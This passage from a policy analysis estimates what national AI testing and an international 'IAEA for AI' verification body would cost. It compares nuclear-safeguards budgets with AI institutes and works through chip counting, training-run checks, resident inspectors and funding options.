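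Some of the differences make AI oversight cheaper. The ease of copying a model helps thieves, but it also means that a test result for one copy applies to every identical copy, whereas an IAEA inspector has to visit each reactor. If there were 50 important new models a year and a thorough evaluation of each cost $2.6 million, as each extra report would under the US center's 2027 request, the total would be $130 million. It's encouraging that this isn't wildly different from the IAEA's budget, but the comparison doesn't show much, because the 50 is invented and the cost per evaluation is uncertain.

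Labour costs push the other way. The IAEA pays its safeguards staff an average of about €159,000 ($172,000). The Institute for Progress uses a figure of about $350,000 per person for the US center. At that rate, 800 people would cost $281 million before computing costs, or one and a half times the IAEA's safeguards budget. Hiring may also be harder. The CTBTO had fewer than 5% of its posts vacant in 2025, while NIST's AI programme fell well short of its authorised staffing.

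So the nuclear budget isn't a reliable basis for setting an AI oversight budget, but it has some value as a check on scale. A proposal to oversee AI worldwide for $5 million a year would deserve suspicion, because the IAEA spends almost that much (€4.5 million, or about $4.9 million) just on managing and evaluating its safeguards work.

### What states were willing to pay

Governments negotiate the IAEA's budget, so it may reflect what they are willing to pay more than what inspections cost. The zero-growth policy behind it, which Carlson and Tilemann call a blunt instrument, doesn't show what safeguards ought to cost.

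The IAEA's regular budget understates how much money its nuclear security work needs. This work helps states protect material from theft and sabotage, and the agency planned €50.3 million of it for 2026. The regular budget covers €7.3 million, or 15%, which is about as much as Canada's AI institute needs. Donors have to provide the other €43.0 million.

Member states don't always pay even the sums they have agreed to. In September 2023, The Japan Times reported that draft documents showed a gap of about €220 million in the IAEA's €650 million budget, with the United States and China owing the most. The OPCW has had the same problem more recently, with a quarter of its agreed funding missing.

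Still, the budgets give some indication of what governments value. Governments have paid for safeguards for decades, through many changes of leadership, and add voluntary money for the parts they value most, so they probably see some use in the inspections. The AI budgets also come from political bargaining, so comparing them with the nuclear ones is a fair way to compare priorities, though not to determine how much testing is needed. By this measure, Britain gives AI testing a high priority, and the United States, which gave its center $10 million a year for three years running, does not.

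### Access and money

More money also may not produce more oversight, although the argument from budgets assumes it would. In August 2025 the IAEA estimated that applying Iran's additional protocol and monitoring its commitments under the 2015 nuclear deal would cost €10.4 million a year. Donors had pledged enough to cover their share until the end of January 2026, but inspectors could not get into the bombed sites.

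AI testers have faced a milder version of this. According to the Institute for Progress, the US agency that protects critical infrastructure from cyberattacks still didn't have access to Mythos weeks after its release. Without access, a larger testing budget would not have helped the agency.

Funding still matters. A right of access is of little use without staff who can understand what they receive, and a developer can answer a request with thousands of pages of technical documents. A well-funded institute may also get more voluntary access, because companies have a reason to share a model with testers who can find weaknesses in it.

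The UK institute lacks a right of access, whereas the EU AI Office has one but is short of staff. Hiring another 40 people would double the Office's safety unit, which tests the most capable models. At the Commission's estimate of €146,000 per post, this would cost €5.8 million a year (about $6.3 million), or 8% of the UK institute's budget. The Office would still have to find qualified people willing to take the jobs.

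## What international verification of AI would need and might cost

An international body that kept inspectors at 100 large AI data centres and tested the leading models might cost about $300 million a year, or 1.6 times what the IAEA spends on safeguards. This is an illustrative figure calculated from the components below, and no one proposing such a body has endorsed it. Inspectors could start counting chips almost at once if governments let them in, but nobody yet has a proven way to confirm what those chips computed.

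### Who wants an "IAEA for AI"

The idea of an IAEA for AI gained support in mid-2023, when academics, companies, states, the Pope and the UN Secretary-General proposed it, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025). It came closer to official policy in September 2026, when leaders and ministers of 21 countries and the European Commission signed a joint statement on AI. The signatories asked UN members to consider a new body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI passes agreed levels of capability, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). Germany, Canada, Australia and Singapore signed. The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India did not, so a body limited to the signatories would not cover most of the companies it was meant to monitor.

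Hallas (2026) notes in *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI* that the statement echoes a proposal by Anthropic. The day after the statement's release, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman told the UN Security Council that the risks needed government action, not just self-regulation. Swartz (2026) writes in *AI CEOs Warn UN Security Council of Humanity-Level Risks, Urge Global Standards* that this put them at odds with President Trump.

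Supporters of international checks on AI want very different things from them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) starts with outside evaluators who work inside each company with the same access as employees, much as bank supervisors sometimes do. He puts coordination with authoritarian governments last and names verification as one of its difficulties. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says that halting AI development is infeasible and undesirable.

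The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US nonprofit, wants to halt large AI training runs. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues drafted a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs that use more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations, and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10<sup>22</sup>. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup>, and many other existing models also exceeded the proposed limit. The ban could last for decades. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for it doesn't exist.

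Other proposals fall between these two. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes Robinson's plan for a UN-convened agency by 2028, starting with talks between the US and China. Belfield discusses an International AI Organisation modelled partly on the International Civil Aviation Organization, which audits how well governments regulate aviation, while governments oversee the airlines. An AI version would need far fewer inspectors but would have to rely on national bodies, some as small as the US center.

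Belfield lists three main objections from critics: countries disagree about the risks, AI is intangible software, and the IAEA has failed. He answers the third by pointing out that the IAEA's first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and that most assessments of the agency are favourable. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) lists further objections, including that private companies play a large role and that no event has united opinion as Hiroshima did.

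The cost of verification gets less attention. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, expected states to be less willing to accept costly checks for AI than for nuclear weapons because AI security was a low priority for them, though he thought this might change. The September statement suggests that it has changed for some governments, but the United States and China, the two that matter most for a treaty, have gone only as far as a hotline for reporting incidents.

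### Finding data centres and counting chips

What inspectors would check depends on the treaty. Verifying a limit on computing power would require counting chips and knowing something about how they were used, while verifying a ban on dangerous abilities would require testing finished models. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) sorts ten methods into those that work from outside a country, those that need access to its sites, and those that need special hardware.

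| Task | Nearest nuclear method | Does the technique exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Find large data centres | Satellite images and trade data, used to look for undeclared sites | Yes |
| Count the chips | Material accounting, seals and cameras | Yes, with access |
| Confirm what a training run did | Instruments that monitor a plutonium plant as it runs | Mostly still research |
| Test finished models | Laboratory analysis of samples, loosely | Yes, but a pass doesn't prove safety |

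The largest AI data centres are hard to hide. An H100, the Nvidia chip that many proposals use as their unit of computing power, draws about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need about 70 megawatts before cooling. That requires a large building and a high-capacity grid connection, which show up in satellite images and electricity data. *AML for AI as a verification mechanism*, a forum post, suggests using these signs to track AI infrastructure and spot preparations for large training runs. It mentions a commercial database of AI data centres that may already do something similar.

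Sixteen H100s, on the other hand, draw about 11 kilowatts, roughly what five kettles use. Scher and colleagues nevertheless want to ban any group of more than 16 outside monitored sites. An H100 can do about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. If 16 of them run at 40% of that speed, the time they need to reach the treaty's limit is:

10<sup>24</sup> ÷ (16 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4) = 1.6 × 10<sup>8</sup> seconds, or about five years

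On these assumptions, a hidden group of 16 chips could pass the lower threshold of 10<sup>22</sup> in 18 days but would need years to train a banned model, which is some reason to set the limit at 16. However, satellites can't detect a group of chips slightly over that limit in a basement, and 16 chips cost only about $500,000 in 2025.

Counting chips is closer to what the IAEA does already. Chips are separate items that can carry serial numbers, like the fuel assemblies at a power reactor, and don't stick to the pipes. An inspectorate could keep a world account:

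chips unaccounted for = chips made − chips found at declared sites − chips known to be scrapped

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think that physical access can often make up for missing technology. They think inspections could start now, with inspectors visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to check that none leave. The review *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also describes physical inspection as deployable now, but labour-intensive and unable to monitor a site continuously.

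Chips sold before monitoring began would be difficult to track. Scher and colleagues propose tracing them through sales records, compulsory reporting, intelligence, power data, surprise inspections and whistleblowers. The United States and China would each suspect the other of hiding some, and both would have reason to, because the number of unmonitored chips matters, however small their share of the world's total.

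Chips could instead report their own location, which would be cheaper. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply, and the server measures the delay. Nothing travels faster than light, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 km away. This could show that a chip is not on the wrong continent, but not which building it is in. Scher and colleagues regard such remote checks as early-stage, and an owner might defeat some of them by not updating the chip's software.

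### Confirming what the chips did

Counting every chip would not show how the chips are used. The same chips can answer customers' questions one day and train a banned model the next. Nuclear inspectors face part of this problem at enrichment plants, where the same machines can make reactor fuel or bomb material, but a laboratory can measure the product's isotopic composition.

One approach is to make the developer keep a log of each run, with saved copies of the model at regular intervals, and then repeat parts of it. Suppose a run has 10,000 segments and the developer has lied about 2% of them. If inspectors pick 150 at random and repeat them, the chance that they hit at least one false segment is:

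1 − 0.98<sup>150</sup> = 95%

The check takes 1.5% of the original computing, so checking a $500 million run would cost $7.5 million. It is difficult because chips working in parallel don't always produce the same numbers twice. Inspectors therefore have to allow some difference, and a developer could try to hide cheating within it. The log also leaves out anything the developer did on undeclared chips.

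Inspectors can't repeat a run without the code and data, and no sensible company would give these trade secrets to a body staffed partly by its foreign rivals' governments. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025) describes a scheme whose two main parts are simple special-purpose devices installed in data centres and a separate data centre that both sides have verified. In principle, sensitive checks could run in the separate data centre, which would release only the result. Harack and colleagues think verifying rules on data-centre AI looks possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort.

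The effort to verify AI agreements has been small so far. About 40 people attended what *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* (nacicankaya) calls the first AI treaty verification workshop of its kind. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, August 2026) still described the engineers working on the technology as a small group. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025), which drew on interviews with 18 experts, found that the field had many separate mechanisms but little clarity on how to combine them so that one covers another's weak points.

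*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a four-level scale for AI audits, whose top level includes short-notice inspections, destructive tests on sample chips and continuous monitoring for deception. The scale's creators say the top level isn't yet feasible, technically or organisationally. Until the necessary hardware exists, an inspectorate would have to compensate with on-site staff.

### Testing the finished models

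National institutes already test finished models, so an international body could borrow their methods and perhaps their staff. Its tests would have the same limitation, because a low score doesn't prove that a model is safe.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts verifying AI with verifying nuclear treaties, which relies on physical measurements. Research into the inner workings of AI models might one day offer something comparable, but its results are not yet conclusive enough for all experts to accept. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that without such a method, an "IAEA for AI" would copy the institution but not the means of verification that makes it work.

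This is a strong argument against a treaty that bans abilities. It is weaker against a treaty that limits computing power, since chips and electricity are physical. But computing power is only a stand-in for what people worry about, and it becomes a worse one over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. After three years, 16 chips could do what once took 432, and a 16-chip limit would have to drop below one chip to give the same protection.

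They also propose restricting some AI research and checking on researchers through interviews, intelligence and whistleblowers. They estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. Interviewing 10,000 people once a year, at two working days per interview including the paperwork, would take about 90 full-time staff. At the Institute for Progress's figure of $350,000 per person, that comes to $32 million. That cost is manageable, but persuading 10,000 scientists and their governments to accept the interviews would be harder.

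### An illustrative budget

Proposals for an international AI body often neglect funding, complains Curl (2024), in *A Financial Primer on a New International AI Organization*. He reviewed the budgets of 20 international organisations and estimated what an AI body would cost for each job it might do:

| Job | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| Building scientific consensus | $5 million to $50 million |
| Political coordination | $50 million to $500 million |
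| Enforcing standards | $50 million to $500 million |
| Managing systemic risks and crises | $100 million to $1 billion |
| Joint research | $1 billion to $10 billion |
| Sharing the benefits of AI | $1 billion to $10 billion |

An inspectorate belongs in the third row. That row's cost range is very wide because Curl based it on what existing organisations cost rather than on the work AI inspectors would do. Estimating each component of the cost separately shows which assumptions matter.

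The first unknown is the number of sites. There is no agreed count of data centres big enough to train a leading model, partly because there is no agreed size threshold, so the 100 used here is an assumption. It is roughly the right size, though. A one-gigawatt AI data centre costs very roughly $50 billion, and the four largest American builders plan to spend up to $740 billion in 2026, enough for about 15 such sites. Adding older sites, smaller ones and those in China could plausibly bring the total to 100. A total in the thousands would require a much lower size threshold.

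At the IAEA's average of about $143,000 per site, verifying 100 sites would cost $14.3 million a year, slightly less than the US center's 2026 budget. This estimate is almost certainly too low, because the IAEA's average includes many minor sites, while all 100 of these would be among the most valuable industrial sites in the world.

Resident inspectors are a more realistic model, given how little can be verified remotely. Four per site at $350,000 each gives:

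100 sites × 4 inspectors × $350,000 = $140 million a year

Four people on 40-hour weeks cannot staff even one post around the clock, because they cover only 160 of the week's 168 hours, before holidays. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles set a precedent for more thorough monitoring. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) reports that 30 American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years and watched every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Stationing 30 people at each of 100 data centres would cost $1.05 billion a year.

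Somebody also has to test models and analyse what the inspectors send back. For model testing, the budget below uses the Institute for Progress's figure of $84 million for a fully equipped US center. For laboratories, information analysis and computing, it uses the IAEA's spending in those areas. The $250,000 a year per site for cameras, seals and monitoring devices is a guess.

| Item | Yearly cost |
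|---|---|
| Resident inspectors | $140 million |
| Equipment at the sites | $25 million |
| Model testing | $84 million |
| Laboratories, information analysis and computing | $49 million |
| **Total** | **$298 million** |

The estimate has no separate line for administration because the staff cost and the $84 million already include overheads. It is probably a little low, since an international body would also have to pay for things like translators and meetings of its member states. It also excludes the cost of interviewing researchers.

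The total changes with the number of sites and the depth of inspection as follows:

| Number of sites | Occasional visits, at the IAEA's average cost | Four residents per site | Thirty residents per site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | $88 million | $174 million | $402 million |
| 100 | $98 million | $298 million | $1.2 billion |
| 500 | $155 million | $958 million | $5.5 billion |

The column for occasional visits adds only the model testing, because the IAEA's average already covers laboratories and analysis. Most of the cells fall within Curl's range of $50 million to $500 million for enforcing standards, but the range is so wide that this is only slight support for the estimates.

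Stationing inspectors permanently at 100 data centres, as the United States did at the Soviet missile plant in Votkinsk, would cost 12 times as much as visiting them occasionally. It would also require 3,000 inspectors, and the field's first workshop drew about 40 people. Recruitment would therefore limit this option long before funding did.

Engineers cannot determine which column is right, because that depends on how much doubt a government will accept. The same was true in 1963, when the United States wanted at least seven on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on underground nuclear tests and the Soviet Union would accept three. War on the Rocks points out that neither number came from a seismologist. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests.

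### What could make it cheaper or dearer

The biggest help to verification is that a handful of companies make nearly all advanced AI chips. Inspectors could record new chips as they leave the factory and wouldn't have to search for them later. Nuclear inspectors don't have this advantage with uranium, which is mined in many countries.

Better verification hardware could save labour. If it allowed each site to have one resident inspector instead of four, 100 sites would cost $105 million less a year, and $500 million spent on developing the hardware would pay for itself in about five years. The Institute for Progress recommends speeding up its development.

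Cheaper monitoring may also help an agreement last. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models two rival countries that agree to pause advanced AI. Each country keeps to the deal only while the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than the country gains from cooperating. As chips improve during the pause, a country that cheats can catch up with the frozen frontier faster, which leaves the other less time to react. In one worked example, the pause is sustainable for 18.9 months. Joint safety research that both sides can verify extends it to 25.5 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8 months. These durations depend on Gan's inputs, but the mechanism is plausible, and it implies that a monitoring budget that is adequate in the first year may not be in the third.

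Matching industry pay, however, would raise the cost. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, and that of senior engineers at leading AI companies at $500,000 to $3 million. Paying 400 residents $500,000 each would cost $200 million before benefits, compared with $140 million for everything in the estimate above. Not all of them would need to be senior engineers, since technicians can count chips and check seals, but the team would need someone who can tell when a developer's explanation makes no sense.

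Keeping staff is another problem. Andersson Sundén and colleagues say that the OPCW already loses expertise because it limits its staff to seven years. They also note that the chemical weapons procedures of 1997 still largely work, while AI changes every 6 to 24 months. An AI inspectorate would have to keep rewriting its procedures and retraining its staff.

The cost of resident inspectors could double if the United States and China did not trust a neutral inspectorate to send one team to each site. If each country insisted on its own people, as the United States and the Soviet Union did at Votkinsk and in Utah, the $140 million would become $280 million. Past treaties suggest they might. In a database of 99 verification arrangements, the parties inspected each other in 58 of the 61 bilateral ones, according to Uppsala University's *Who Watches?*. Multilateral treaties used an institution's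 inspectors nearly half the time.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new organisation that would need fewer people on site. It would rely first on continuous monitoring of electricity, chip exports and cloud services, and send inspectors when something looked unusual or a state requested it. Only the top sites would get routine visits. Unusual computing activity would trigger some inspections automatically, because states have historically been reluctant to request inspections of countries with powerful allies. The automatic trigger is sensible, though a false alarm would send foreign inspectors to a company that had done nothing wrong.

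The largest cost of inspections may be idle computing capacity, which would fall on data centre owners and not appear in the inspectorate's accounts. A $50 billion data centre whose equipment lasts five years loses $10 billion in value a year. If inspections idled 1% of its capacity, the owner would lose about $100 million a year, roughly 60 times the cost of the inspectors and their equipment at that site. This estimate is somewhat high, because the building lasts longer than the chips and many sites are smaller. Developers would still have good reason to care more about how inspections work than about any fee.

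### Who might pay

States could pay for verification through assessed contributions, as they do for the IAEA and CTBTO. Curl argues that each member's contribution should depend on how much it benefits. The International Maritime Organization, for instance, charges members according to the tonnage of their merchant fleets. An AI verification body could charge members according to the computing power in their countries.

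Charging countries in proportion to their monitored computing power would be fair, but also risky. If the United States had 70% of that computing power, it would owe $209 million of the $298 million, and one late payment could stop most inspections. The IAEA already has a milder version of this problem. A cap on any one country's share would limit the damage, but countries with hardly any AI industry would have to pay more.

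Curl also wants the body to do its core work without relying on voluntary contributions. An AI inspectorate would regularly upset either the US or China, and neither should be able to punish it by withdrawing a donation. Members that fell behind on payments could lose benefits such as access to model evaluations, which might matter more to them than losing a vote.

Developers could pay as well. Curl gives the example of an audit fee of about $200,000 for each of the roughly 45 companies able to build their own large models. This would raise around $9 million a year, only 3% of the $298 million. To cover all of it, each company would have to pay $6.6 million, which the largest could easily afford but which might put a small laboratory out of business. A charge per site or per chip would spread the burden better. A 0.1% levy on AI chips would raise $100 million from every $100 billion of sales,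 and it would be easy to collect because there are few chip makers.

If a treaty fixed the fee rate, companies would have little influence over their inspectors. But only companies would pay the fees, so the system would raise nothing from a government that trained models in its own secret data centre, which is the site other states would most want to inspect.
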